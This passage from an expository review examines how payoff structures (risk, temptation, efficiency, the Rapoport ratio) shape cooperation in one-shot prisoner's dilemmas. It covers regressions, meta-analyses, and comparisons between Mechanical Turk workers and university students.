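Mengel took advantage of the fact that different researchers had used different payoffs. In 73 of the games in her data, participants either played once or changed partners at random between rounds. She treated each game as one observation and used a linear regression to relate its average cooperation rate to the three measures. The estimated equation was:

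cooperation rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × RISK + 0.003 × TEMPT + 0.291 × EFF.

For the game with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, the equation predicts a cooperation rate of 30 percent. Raising S from 1 to 3 lowers RISK from 0.75 to 0.25 and increases the predicted rate to 43 percent. Changing T barely affects the prediction because the coefficient on TEMPT is almost zero.

Mengel concluded that risk best explains the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, whereas temptation best explains those between games that partners repeat a known number of times. She also found that women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high, with no difference on average. In a post for the LSE Business Review, she wrote that policies that reduce the risk of cooperating, such as information campaigns or direct transfers, are likely to work better than policies that reduce the temptation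 to defect.

The RISK measure is awkward for comparing studies. It equals 1 in every game where S is zero, whether a cooperator who meets a defector loses 10 cents or 10 dollars. It also falls if the experimenter adds a fixed amount to every payoff. Some of the variation in RISK between studies therefore reflects where each experimenter set the zero point rather than how much participants stood to lose.

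Besides payoffs, the pooled studies also differed in their instructions, their descriptions of the task and much else. Mengel ran the additional experiments partly in the laboratory and partly on Mechanical Turk. If experimenters who chose high-risk payoffs also tended to use procedures that discourage cooperation, the regression would attribute the effect of those procedures to RISK.

### The re-analysis: no effect or too little data?

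Gächter and colleagues ran the same regression on subsets of the 73 games. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
| Payoff ranking met | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| Ranking and efficiency condition met | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
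| Ranking met, efficiency condition not met | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

Seven of the 73 games do not have the payoff ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. In some of them, P equals S, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. In two, S is larger than P, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. Removing these seven games cuts the RISK coefficient by almost half. Much of Mengel's result therefore came from the contrast between prisoner's dilemmas and games in which players lose nothing by cooperating with a defector. This contrast provides little evidence on whether moderate differences in risk matter within the prisoner's dilemma.

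Imposing the efficiency condition as well leaves 36 games and gives a RISK coefficient of −0.045. With this coefficient, raising S from 1 to 3 in the earlier example would increase cooperation by only 2 percentage points, not 13. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.21, which includes both zero and Mengel's original −0.255. An analysis with this standard error would detect a true coefficient of −0.255 only about half the time, and a true coefficient of −0.142 about one time in five.

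Gächter and colleagues tested whether the smaller sample alone could explain the weak result for RISK in the 36 games that meet the efficiency condition. In the 30 games that meet the payoff ranking but fail this condition, the RISK coefficient is about four times as large, at −0.178. They took this as a sign that RISK matters mainly in games that fail the condition, and that sample size alone does not explain the weak result in the other 36. They suggested that this is because, when a mixed pair earns the most in total, a higher S both lowers RISK and makes the best outcome for the pair more attractive.

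The explanation is plausible, but these estimates do not establish it. The difference between −0.178 and −0.045 has a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily have arisen by chance, and neither coefficient is significantly different from zero. The re-analysis shows that Mengel's finding on RISK depends on games that many researchers would exclude, but RISK may still affect cooperation in the games that remain.

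The same uncertainty applies to TEMPT. Its coefficient goes from practically zero to −0.492, so an increase of 0.1 in TEMPT would lower cooperation by about 5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.11 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with a large effect of temptation or with none. When the reward rises from 3 to 6 dollars in the Santa Barbara games, the coefficients from all 73 games imply that cooperation would rise by 10 points, and those from the 36 games imply 31. The observed increase was 37. This comparison slightly favours a role for temptation, although two of the Santa Barbara games fail the efficiency condition.

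EFF is the most consistent of the three measures. Its coefficient is between 0.29 and 0.44 in every row, and it is close to conventional statistical significance even in the 36-game sample.

### Fifteen games without feedback

*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that provides better evidence on RISK, because everyone received the same instructions and played every game. In two sessions at the University of Nottingham, 62 students each played 15 games that met both the payoff ranking and the efficiency condition. They played the games in random order and saw no results until they had made all their choices. One randomly drawn game determined their pay, which averaged £11.86, including £3 for turning up.

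The payoffs covered nearly the whole possible range. RISK varied from 0.04 to 1, TEMPT from 0.10 to 0.49, EFF from 0.04 to 0.98 and the Rapoport ratio from 0.02 to 0.88. Cooperation rates ranged from 37 to 77 percent. In one game (T = 12, R = 10.8, P = 4.8, S = 4.6), 35 percent of players defected, even though defecting gained them only 1.2 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector.

The table shows the estimated effect of moving each measure from its lowest to its highest value in the experiment, with the other two held constant. The figures are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors that Gächter and colleagues report.

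| Measure | Change in cooperation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| RISK | −4 points | −11 to +3 |
| TEMPT | −3 points | −10 to +3 |
| EFF | +38 points | +26 to +49 |

The evidence against a large effect of RISK is much stronger here than in the pooled data. Mengel's coefficient of −0.255 would imply a fall in cooperation of about 24 points over the same range, which is far outside the interval, though a small effect remains possible. For TEMPT, the interval excludes the fall of about 19 points implied by the large coefficient from the 36 pooled games.

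The 2021 version of the paper nevertheless said in its abstract that temptation reduced cooperation in this experiment, though its introduction called the evidence suggestive. The 2024 version reports no statistically significant effect. One reason for caution is that the three measures did not vary independently across the 15 games. Only a few pairs of games differed in one measure alone, so the estimates rely on the assumption that each measure has a separate, straight-line effect. Gächter and colleagues later avoided this problem by designing eight games that cover every combination of high and low values of the three measures.

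### Meta-analyses of the Rapoport ratio

Much larger collections of studies use the Rapoport ratio as their only measure of the payoffs. In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (2022), Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues analysed 660 cooperation rates from 511 studies of American participants between 1956 and 2017. The studies covered 63,342 people, and all but 34 of the rates came from college students. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether cooperation had changed over time, but they also estimated the effect of the ratio.

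That estimate was 0.44 (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.76) on the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds of cooperating. If half of participants cooperate in one game, a coefficient of 0.44 implies that about 55 percent will cooperate in a game whose ratio is 0.5 higher. When Yuan and colleagues included seven extreme cooperation rates they had first left out, the coefficient fell to 0.37.

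The coefficient of 0.44 combines the ratio's effects in one-shot and repeated games. The analysis includes repetition only as a control variable, which allows average cooperation to differ between the two kinds of game but assumes that the ratio has the same effect in both. In a repeated game, a higher ratio may increase cooperation partly by making it more worthwhile to maintain a good relationship with the partner, a motive that does not exist in one-shot play.

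The data also combine prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common account that benefits everyone. The ratio can describe these games too. Suppose that n people each start with 1 dollar, and that every dollar in the account pays m dollars to each member. If everyone contributes, each receives nm, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. The highest possible payoff, 1 + (n − 1)m, goes to someone who contributes nothing while all the others contribute everything. The lowest, m, goes to someone who contributes alone. The ratio is therefore

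(nm − 1)/[1 + (n − 2)m].

The cooperation index, (R − P)/(T − S), equals one third in a four-person public goods game where each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every member (m = 0.4), the same as in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. Treating the two games as equivalent assumes that people respond to one partner as they would to a group of three, and that the share of money contributed is comparable to the share of people who cooperate.

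*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2025) is a larger and more recent meta-analysis. It includes 2,340 cooperation rates from studies around the world and again combines both types of game. In studies where participants could not communicate, the coefficient on the ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.07. In many experiments, participants had only imagined a partner, played a computer or unknowingly faced responses that the experimenter had planned. When Jin and colleagues kept only the studies with real partners, the coefficient rose to 1.13.

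The next table compares these estimates with those from the two Californian experiments. The last column shows the predicted cooperation rate after the ratio rises by 0.5, starting from a game in which half of participants cooperate. The Chapman figure comes from the cooperation rates at rewards of 3 and 6 dollars.

| Data | Logit coefficient | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara | 3.32 | 84% |
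| Chapman | 1.8 | 71% |
| Jin and colleagues, real partners | 1.13 | 64% |
| Jin and colleagues, all studies | 0.89 | 61% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.44 | 55% |

Both experiments found a much stronger response than the meta-analyses. The experiments varied the payoffs and kept the procedure the same, whereas the meta-analytic coefficients come mainly from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Researchers also don't choose payoffs at random. For example, if they use more generous payoffs where they expect little cooperation, a comparison between studies will understate the effect of the ratio. The low pooled coefficients are therefore weak evidence that the Santa Barbara response was unusually large. The lower Chapman figure is stronger evidence, because it comes from a controlled experiment with the same payoffs.

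Jin and colleagues do not estimate the ratio's effect separately for one-shot and repeated play either. Their models distinguish people who kept the same partner from people who did not, but the second group includes participants who played many rounds with changing partners. The models allow the effect of sanctions, but not that of the ratio, to differ between the two groups. The ratio explained about 1.8 percent of the variation in cooperation beyond what study and sample characteristics explained, compared with 3.4 percent for sanctions and 3.6 percent for communication, each tested in the same way.

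Jin and colleagues also pooled 74 comparisons from 43 studies that had varied the conflict between individual and common interests within the same experiment, which avoided comparing different studies. Greater conflict reduced cooperation by 0.49 standard deviations on average, roughly equivalent to a fall in the cooperation rate from 50 to 29 percent when participants choose between cooperating and defecting. However, small studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers are less likely to publish weak results, so the true average may be smaller. The comparisons also distinguish only high from low conflict, so they cannot be used to tell whether participants were responding to temptation, risk or the gain from mutual cooperation.

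In the same meta-analysis, students and non-students did not differ significantly in average cooperation. Average cooperation was slightly higher in online studies than in laboratory studies, but in the full data the difference could be due to chance. Among studies with real partners the difference was clearer, equivalent to 57 percent online and 50 percent in the laboratory. The models assume that the ratio has the same effect online as in the laboratory, so they cannot show whether online participants respond less to changes in payoffs.

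## Early online evidence from Mechanical Turk

The laboratory experiments do not show whether people online cooperate as often as students do, or whether they respond as strongly when the payoffs change. Early studies on Mechanical Turk give much more evidence on the first question than on the second.

### Cooperation rates online and in the laboratory

In *The Online Laboratory*, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) argued that online experiments can be as valid as laboratory ones and need far less money and time. In the published version (2011), they compared 155 Mechanical Turk workers with 30 participants at Harvard University in the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The Harvard payoffs were T = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 0 dollars, plus 5 dollars for turning up. Every amount was a tenth as large online, so the Rapoport ratio was 0.40 in both samples.

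On Mechanical Turk, 47 percent of participants cooperated, compared with 37 percent at Harvard. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but with only 30 people in the laboratory group, this is weak evidence that the rates are the same. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points lower online to 29 points higher.

The workers also answered five questions about the payoffs, such as which choice would earn them more money. Only 74 of the 155 got all five right, and 39 percent of those 74 cooperated. The reported figures imply that about 54 percent of the other 81 did, roughly what random choice would produce. Horton and colleagues saw the 39 percent as close agreement with the laboratory, but the Harvard participants did not answer the questions, so this compares a screened group with an unscreened one. The comparison is also no more precise than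 the first, with an interval of about 20 points on either side.

The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people play very similarly on Mechanical Turk and in the laboratory across a wide range of economic games, even though laboratory stakes are generally about ten times higher.

Snowberg and Yariv (2021) used far larger samples in *Testing the Waters*. They gave a paid survey that included a prisoner's dilemma to almost all the undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and to Mechanical Turk workers. Some of the students had previously volunteered for laboratory experiments, so they could compare those volunteers with the whole student body. The cooperation rates below come from the paper's online appendix.

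| Sample | Participants | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All Caltech students in the survey | 819 | 32% |
| Students who had taken part in laboratory experiments | 350 | 33% |
| Mechanical Turk, original pay | 995 | 43% |
| Mechanical Turk, half pay | 1,264 | 44% |
| Mechanical Turk, half pay, attention checks passed | 1,052 | 44% |

The 11-point gap between the students and the original online sample is more than five times its standard error. Self-selection into the laboratory does not explain the gap, because the volunteers cooperated about as much as students in general. The gender or racial make-up of the student body does not explain it either, because the students' cooperation rate rose by no more than 2 points when Snowberg and Yariv reweighted them to match the general population on gender or on race.

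Caltech students did better than the online workers on tests of reasoning, however, and in both groups people with higher scores defected more. (In Santa Barbara, students with higher SAT scores cooperated more.) Some of the gap may therefore come from Caltech being exceptionally selective, and students elsewhere might cooperate more.

The two studies estimated almost identical gaps, of 10 and 11 points, but only one was statistically significant. An experiment with 30 laboratory participants and 155 workers would detect a true gap of 11 points only about one time in five. The simplest reading is that Mechanical Turk workers cooperated somewhat more than students at these universities, and that the Harvard sample was too small to show it.

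The studies differ in how much screening changed the results. In the earlier experiment, the gap almost disappeared among workers who understood the payoffs. Snowberg and Yariv added three attention checks when they repeated their survey in 2019, and 212 of the 1,264 workers failed at least one. Excluding those 212 barely changed the cooperation rate, because they cooperated about 45 percent of the time, much like everyone else.

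This may be because the two kinds of screening detect different people. An attention check detects participants who aren't reading, while a question about payoffs also detects those who read carefully but misunderstand the game. Random choices also barely change an average already near one half, so the cooperation rate can stay about the same after screening even if the original sample was inattentive.

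The repeat survey also halved the pay, from a dollar for every 300 tokens earned to a dollar for every 600, with almost no effect on cooperation. This is some evidence that low stakes don't explain the higher online rate, although the tenfold difference in stakes in the Harvard comparison was much larger. The workers were older than the students on average, which may also matter.

### Varying the benefit of cooperation

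Neither study varied the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so neither could measure how payoffs affect cooperation. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) varied them in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, with 308 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each worker and an anonymous partner started with 10 cents and decided how much to transfer to the other. The experimenters multiplied every transferred cent by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Each worker made only one decision, with one multiplier.

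To compare this game with the others, suppose first that a player must transfer everything or nothing. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c. Leaving aside the starting money, the four payoffs are:

- R = b − c, because each player pays the cost and receives the benefit;
- S = −c, because the player pays and receives nothing;
- T = b, because the player receives the benefit without paying;
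- P = 0, because nobody pays or receives anything.

The Rapoport ratio is then

(R − P)/(T − S) = (b − c)/(b + c).

Dividing the top and bottom by c gives (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = b/c is the multiplier. Adding the 10 cents back to every payoff does not change the ratio. The table lists the payoffs in cents, including the starting money.

| Multiplier | Participants | T | R | P | S | Rapoport ratio |
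|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.82 |

Raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 increases the ratio slightly more than raising it from 5 to 10. All five games meet the efficiency condition, which here requires only that b exceed c.

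In games of this type, defecting gains a player exactly c whether the partner cooperates or defects, so T − R equals P − S. In the altruism model, a player should therefore cooperate whenever they value a cent for the partner at more than c/b of a cent for themselves, regardless of what they expect the partner to do. That threshold falls from 0.5 at a multiplier of 2 to 0.1 at a multiplier of 10. RISK is the same in all five games, because a player who transfers everything to a defector always loses the full 10 cents. As in the Santa Barbara games, TEMPT falls as EFF rises, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

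### Three peaks

Across all five multipliers, 52 percent of workers transferred everything, 22 percent transferred nothing, 19 percent transferred exactly half, and 6 percent transferred some other amount.

Capraro and colleagues used logistic regressions to estimate how each share changed with the multiplier. The last two columns below show approximate percentages at the lowest and highest multipliers, calculated from the regression coefficients.

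| Amount transferred | All workers | Estimate at multiplier 2 | Estimate at multiplier 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Half | 19% | 22% | 15% |
| Everything | 52% | 45% | 65% |

The fall in the share who gave nothing (p = 0.02) and the rise in the share who gave everything (p = 0.01) are statistically significant. Online participants therefore responded to payoffs, even though they started with only 10 cents and each saw a single game. The change in the share who gave half is not significant (p = 0.30), and Capraro and colleagues concluded that this group is insensitive to the multiplier. That conclusion is less certain than the other two results because the data are also compatible with a substantial fall.

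Giving half is difficult to explain with the altruism model. The tenth cent costs the giver as much as the first and benefits the partner as much, so if the first is worth giving, the tenth is too. Giving half is not a fair split either. At a multiplier of 10, someone who transfers 5 cents to a partner who transfers nothing ends up with 5 cents, while the partner ends up with 60.

Capraro and colleagues asked workers to explain their decisions. Of the about 59 who had given half, 24 percent mentioned fairness, 22 percent were unsure what the partner would do and hedged, 16 percent described a compromise between selfishness and generosity, and 15 percent expected the partner to give half as well. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that many workers followed a rule of thumb without calculating what each choice would produce at their particular multiplier. Workers who follow such a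 rule can ignore the payoffs even when they are paying full attention, so a weak response to payoffs isn't necessarily a sign of inattention.

The workers also seemed to respond less to payoffs than the students did. Over the same range of Rapoport ratios, the curve that Rigotti and colleagues fitted to the Santa Barbara data predicts that cooperation rises from 35 to 73 percent, or 38 points. The share of workers who gave everything rose by about 20 points, and their average transfer rose by about 19 percent of the starting money, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 7 to 32. However, the Santa Barbara games had ratios no higher than 0.67, so the prediction for a ratio of 0.82 extends the curve beyond its data. The comparison is also inexact because the students had only two options.

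### What a graded choice does to the comparison

Cooperation in a graded game can be measured in several ways, unlike in a two-action game, which has one obvious cooperation rate. In this experiment, 52 percent of workers cooperated fully, but workers transferred an average of between 62 and 68 percent of their money, depending on what the few who chose other amounts gave. Someone comparing these workers with students could report a difference of 10 points or more simply by switching measures.

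It is also unclear what the workers who gave part of their money would have done with only two options. If all of them had defected, the cooperation rate would have been 52 percent, and if all had cooperated, it would have been 78 percent. The measured response to payoffs could also change. If people who want to compromise would defect at a multiplier of 2 and cooperate at a multiplier of 10, they would respond strongly to the payoffs in a two-action game but give half both times in a graded game. If they would make the same choice at both multipliers, removing the middle option would not increase the response. A graded experiment can therefore show that cooperation rises with its benefit, but the size of the increase may differ in games with two actions.

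### Admitting only people who understand the game

All 308 workers had correctly answered questions about the payoffs before making their decision. The experimenters excluded another 140 people who had made at least one mistake, so the response was measured only among the 69 percent who passed. If the other 140 had taken part and had given everything or nothing at random, the share who gave everything would have risen by about 14 points instead of 20.

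*Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) shows how much people cooperate after passing comprehension questions. It pools 10,951 choices from 31 studies that Capraro's research group had run on Mechanical Turk since 2013. The studies used one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, some with two actions and some with graded transfers, and players started with 10 to 50 cents. Everyone in the data had answered four comprehension questions correctly, including one about which choice would earn them the most.

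Women transferred 49.7 percent of their money on average and men 45.2 percent. People who had just identified keeping the money as more profitable still gave away nearly half of it. Most cooperation in these studies therefore cannot have come from people who thought cooperating would earn them more.

The pooled data can't show how much the screening changed the cooperation rate, because they exclude everyone who failed it. The Harvard comparison gives a rough estimate: workers who passed cooperated about 15 percentage points less than those who failed (39 against 54 percent), although the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Capraro's averages also combine multipliers from 1.1 to 10, equivalent to Rapoport ratios from 0.05 to 0.82. He does not report cooperation for each multiplier, so the data, though extensive, do not show how strongly cooperation depended on the payoffs.

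Screening may remove people who are less educated or less used to such tasks, which would make the sample less representative of the participant pool. Asking which option pays more may also encourage people to think about their own earnings before they choose. But without screening, a high proportion of choices can be meaningless. Rigotti and colleagues later found that choices consistent with the payoffs were much less common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or in the laboratory.

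Many people in the pooled data played a one-shot game more than once. Capraro checked internet addresses and worker accounts and found only 7,322 separate participants, so about a third of the choices came from people already in the data. He used only each person's first choice in his main analysis. In the 2014 experiment, workers with more experience of economic games transferred less.

In that experiment, women were also less likely than men to transfer everything (p = 0.003), whereas in the pooled data women cooperated slightly more. The experiment had only 308 people, so even a result with a small p-value may not replicate in a larger sample.

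### Giving at different prices

The 2014 experiment had no student group. Snowberg and Yariv compared how students and online workers responded to payoffs, but in a different game, the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a passive recipient. Participants in their survey decided how many of 100 tokens to give away. The recipient received half a token, one token or two tokens for each token given, depending on the version. The table shows the average number of tokens given.

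| Recipient gets, per token given | Caltech students | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk, half pay, attention checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a token | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| One token | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Two tokens | 26 | 30 | 29 |

The students gave 17 tokens more when giving was most effective than when it was least effective. The online workers gave only 5 tokens more, and those who passed the attention checks in the repeat survey gave only 3 more. The workers were more generous overall but responded much less to how effective giving was.

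Random choices alone cannot explain this pattern. About 70 percent of workers would have to pick a number from 0 to 100 at random, with the rest behaving like the students, to reduce the response from 17 tokens to 5. The average gift would then be around 40 tokens, well above what the workers gave.

The workers may have wanted different outcomes. Someone who wants both people to end up with the same amount gives 33 tokens when the recipient gets two for each, 50 when the recipient gets one and 67 when the recipient gets half. If some workers want equality and others want the largest total, average giving can therefore change little even if everyone considers the payoffs carefully. The same mix of people might still respond to payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players can receive the same amount by cooperating.

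## Eight games played by students and Mechanical Turk workers

Gächter and colleagues compared how students and online workers responded to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Nottingham students and Mechanical Turk workers played the same eight games, and each worker in a later sample played one of those games. They developed the design from the laboratory pilot, in which 62 students had played 15 games.

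### What the pilot left open

Of Mengel's three measures, only EFF had a clear effect in the pilot. Some pairs of games differed in just one measure, so their cooperation rates could be compared without a regression. The rates differed significantly in five of the seven pairs where only EFF varied, and in none of the six where only RISK varied.

The largest difference in cooperation was between two games with T = £9.80, R = £5 and S = 0. The cooperation rate was 37 percent when P was £4.80 and 76 percent when P was 20 pence. The lower P raised the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection from 20 pence to £4.80. It also cut the loss from cooperating with a defector from £4.80 to 20 pence, a change that RISK does not measure when S is zero.

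Other games in the pilot suggest that the smaller loss was not the main reason for the jump. In two sets of games, S rose from 0 to £4.60 while the other payoffs stayed the same. Cooperation rose from 55 to 65 percent in one set and fell from 60 to 53 percent in the other.

The pilot provided much less evidence about temptation because only one pair of games isolated its effect. When TEMPT rose from 0.10 to 0.30, cooperation fell from 77 to 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

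### Two levels of three measures

For the main experiments, Gächter and colleagues gave each measure a low and a high value: 0.55 or 0.90 for RISK, 0.17 or 0.38 for TEMPT, and 0.20 or 0.60 for EFF. All combinations of these values give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 games. R is always 500 tokens, so T alone determines TEMPT and P alone determines EFF. S must change with P to keep RISK at one of its two values. All eight games meet the payoff ranking and the efficiency condition.

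In the first study, each participant played all eight games in random order and saw no results until the end. In the second, each participant played only one game. The table lists the games in order of Rapoport ratio, with the cooperation rate in each sample.

| Game | T | R | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Rapoport ratio | Students, eight games each | Workers, eight games each | Workers, one game each |
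|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
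| 6 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Games 1 and 3 differ only in TEMPT, games 1 and 2 only in RISK, and games 1 and 5 only in EFF. Each measure has four such pairs, so its effect can be estimated without the assumptions the pilot required.

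The three contrasts differ in size, however. Gächter and colleagues aimed for the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 34 games in Mengel's data that met both conditions. They came fairly close for RISK and TEMPT. For EFF, those percentiles were 0.43 and 0.57, but the low value they used was 0.20, the lowest in the set. This design made a large effect more likely for EFF than for RISK or TEMPT.

RISK also changed by fewer tokens than TEMPT or EFF. Raising TEMPT adds 200 tokens to the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and raising EFF adds the same amount to the gain from mutual cooperation. Raising RISK adds 70 or 140 tokens to the loss from cooperating with a defector, depending on P.

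### Students and workers in the same setting

The first study recruited 162 students from a volunteer database at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Mechanical Turk. Both groups took part online with the same software and nearly identical instructions, so the study compares subject pools rather than laboratory and online settings. A hundred tokens were worth £1 to students and $1 to workers. Students earned £4.79 on average and workers earned $5.00, for about half an hour.

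Participants had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before each decision, or 64 in all. The software paired them in real time. It warned anyone inactive for 30 seconds and removed them after another 30. Three students (2 percent) and 39 workers (24 percent) dropped out. The workers who finished were probably more patient and attentive than those who dropped out. If those 39 workers had stayed and chosen at random, the workers' measured response to payoffs would have been about a quarter smaller.

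Students cooperated in 2.96 of the eight games on average, and workers in 3.91 (p = 0.004). These are 37 and 49 percent of all choices, and the 12-point gap is close to the 11 points that Snowberg and Yariv found between Caltech students and workers. The laboratory cannot be the cause of the gap, because nobody played in one. Random choices are not a plausible cause either. They would pull the workers' rate towards 50 percent, but more than 90 percent of workers would have to choose at random to raise it from 37 to 49, and the workers' response to payoffs would then almost disappear. The workers were also older than the students, at 34 years on average compared with 22, and Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which older people cooperated more.

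### How strongly each group responded

The table shows the estimated change in cooperation, in percentage points, when each measure rises from its lower to its higher value. Each figure is a regression coefficient from Gächter and colleagues multiplied by the increase in the measure, with the 95 percent interval in parentheses. The last row comes from separate regressions that use the Rapoport ratio instead of the three measures.

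| Change in payoffs | Students, eight games each | Workers, eight games each | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK, 0.55 to 0.90 | −3.3 (−8 to +1) | −2.6 (−7 to +2) | −0.4 (−5 to +4) |
| TEMPT, 0.17 to 0.38 | −8.5 (−13 to −4) | −10.5 (−15 to −6) | −0.7 (−5 to +4) |
| EFF, 0.20 to 0.60 | +9.8 (+5 to +14) | +5.8 (0 to +12) | +7.2 (+3 to +12) |
| Rapoport ratio, 0.13 to 0.59 | +17.4 (+11 to +24) | +13.5 (+6 to +21) | +10.4 (+4 to +17) |

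Students and workers who played all eight games cooperated less when TEMPT was higher and more when EFF was higher. Across the values used in these games, TEMPT and EFF had about the same effect on students. Gächter and colleagues call TEMPT the most influential measure because it has the largest coefficients: −0.408 for students and −0.506 for workers, compared with 0.245 and 0.145 for EFF. But a coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit change, and TEMPT varied by only 0.21 in these games, while EFF varied by 0.40.

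The weak result for RISK also looks different when payoffs are measured in tokens. Students' cooperation fell by about 3 points for every 100 tokens added to the loss from cooperating with a defector, and by about 4 points for every 100 tokens added to the gain from exploiting a cooperator. The effect of the loss is not statistically significant, but the experiment does not show that students cared much less about losing a token to a defector than about gaining one from a cooperator. Among workers, the declines were about 2 and 5 points.

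None of the differences between students and Mechanical Turk workers in the response to payoffs is statistically significant. In this sense the student results replicated on Mechanical Turk, although the workers cooperated more overall. The samples are too small to tell how similar the two responses are. Over the full range of the Rapoport ratio, the students' response was 4 points larger than the workers', with an interval from 14 points larger to 6 points smaller.

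The Nottingham students responded much less than those in Santa Barbara. Over the same range of ratios, the curve that Rigotti and colleagues fitted to the Santa Barbara data predicts a rise of 34 points, twice the 17 estimated for Nottingham. The Mechanical Turk workers' response was less than half what the curve predicts, but most of that shortfall also appears among the Nottingham students. Comparing the workers only with the Santa Barbara curve could therefore overstate the effect of using an online pool. The two student experiments differ in several ways, however. The Santa Barbara students took part in classrooms, made a single decision for guaranteed payment, and faced changes only in R.

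### Beliefs about the partner

On the same screen as each decision, participants estimated how likely the other person was to choose option A. They earned nothing for accuracy, because Gächter and colleagues worried that paying for both the decision and the estimate would let participants hedge one against the other.

Beliefs changed in the same direction as behaviour, but by less. When TEMPT rose, students thought cooperation was about 3 points less likely, and when EFF rose, about 6 points more likely. The workers' beliefs changed by about 4 and 3 points, respectively. RISK had practically no effect on beliefs in either pool.

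Gächter and colleagues estimated how much of the payoff response is due to changes in beliefs by multiplying the effect of a payoff measure on beliefs by the effect of beliefs on cooperation. For TEMPT among students, the result is −0.147 × 0.582 = −0.086, or 21 percent of the total effect of −0.408. The share was 15 percent among workers. For EFF, it was 37 percent among students and 23 percent among workers. Most of the response therefore seems to be direct, which agrees with the Chapman University experiment, where cooperation rose far more than expectations did.

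This calculation assumes that nothing else affects both beliefs and choices, but generosity might. Comparing the same people across games removes stable differences in temperament. The 32 participants who cooperated in exactly four of the eight games gave their partner, on average, a 61 percent chance of cooperating in the games where they cooperated and a 46 percent chance in the games where they defected. They may still have guessed that others would do whatever they themselves were inclined to do in that game.

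Beliefs may also help explain the weak effect of RISK. Gächter and colleagues point out that the loss from cooperating with a defector matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway. Consistent with this, second movers in the Chapman experiment almost never cooperated after the first mover defected.

### Inconsistent choices

Each person played every game, so Gächter and colleagues could check whether individuals responded in a consistent direction. For example, someone who cooperates when TEMPT is high should also cooperate in the otherwise identical game where TEMPT is low. For each measure, they counted the participants who responded in the opposite direction to the one expected in at least one of the four pairs of games.

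| Measure | Students with an inconsistent choice | Workers with an inconsistent choice | Expected if everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| TEMPT | 31% | 32% | 68% |
| EFF | 30% | 36% | 68% |

The last column gives the rates expected from a person who tosses a coin for every decision. Such a person is inconsistent in any given pair a quarter of the time, so the probability of being consistent in all four pairs is 0.75⁴, or 0.32.

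Both pools did much better than that, but partly because 33 percent of the students and 30 percent of the workers made the same choice in all eight games and so could not be inconsistent. Among people who changed their choice at least once, about half were inconsistent on TEMPT or EFF, and 55 to 61 percent on RISK. The working paper's appendix reports that 24 percent of students and 16 percent of workers were consistent on every measure, but these figures must be too low if 33 and 30 percent never changed their choice.

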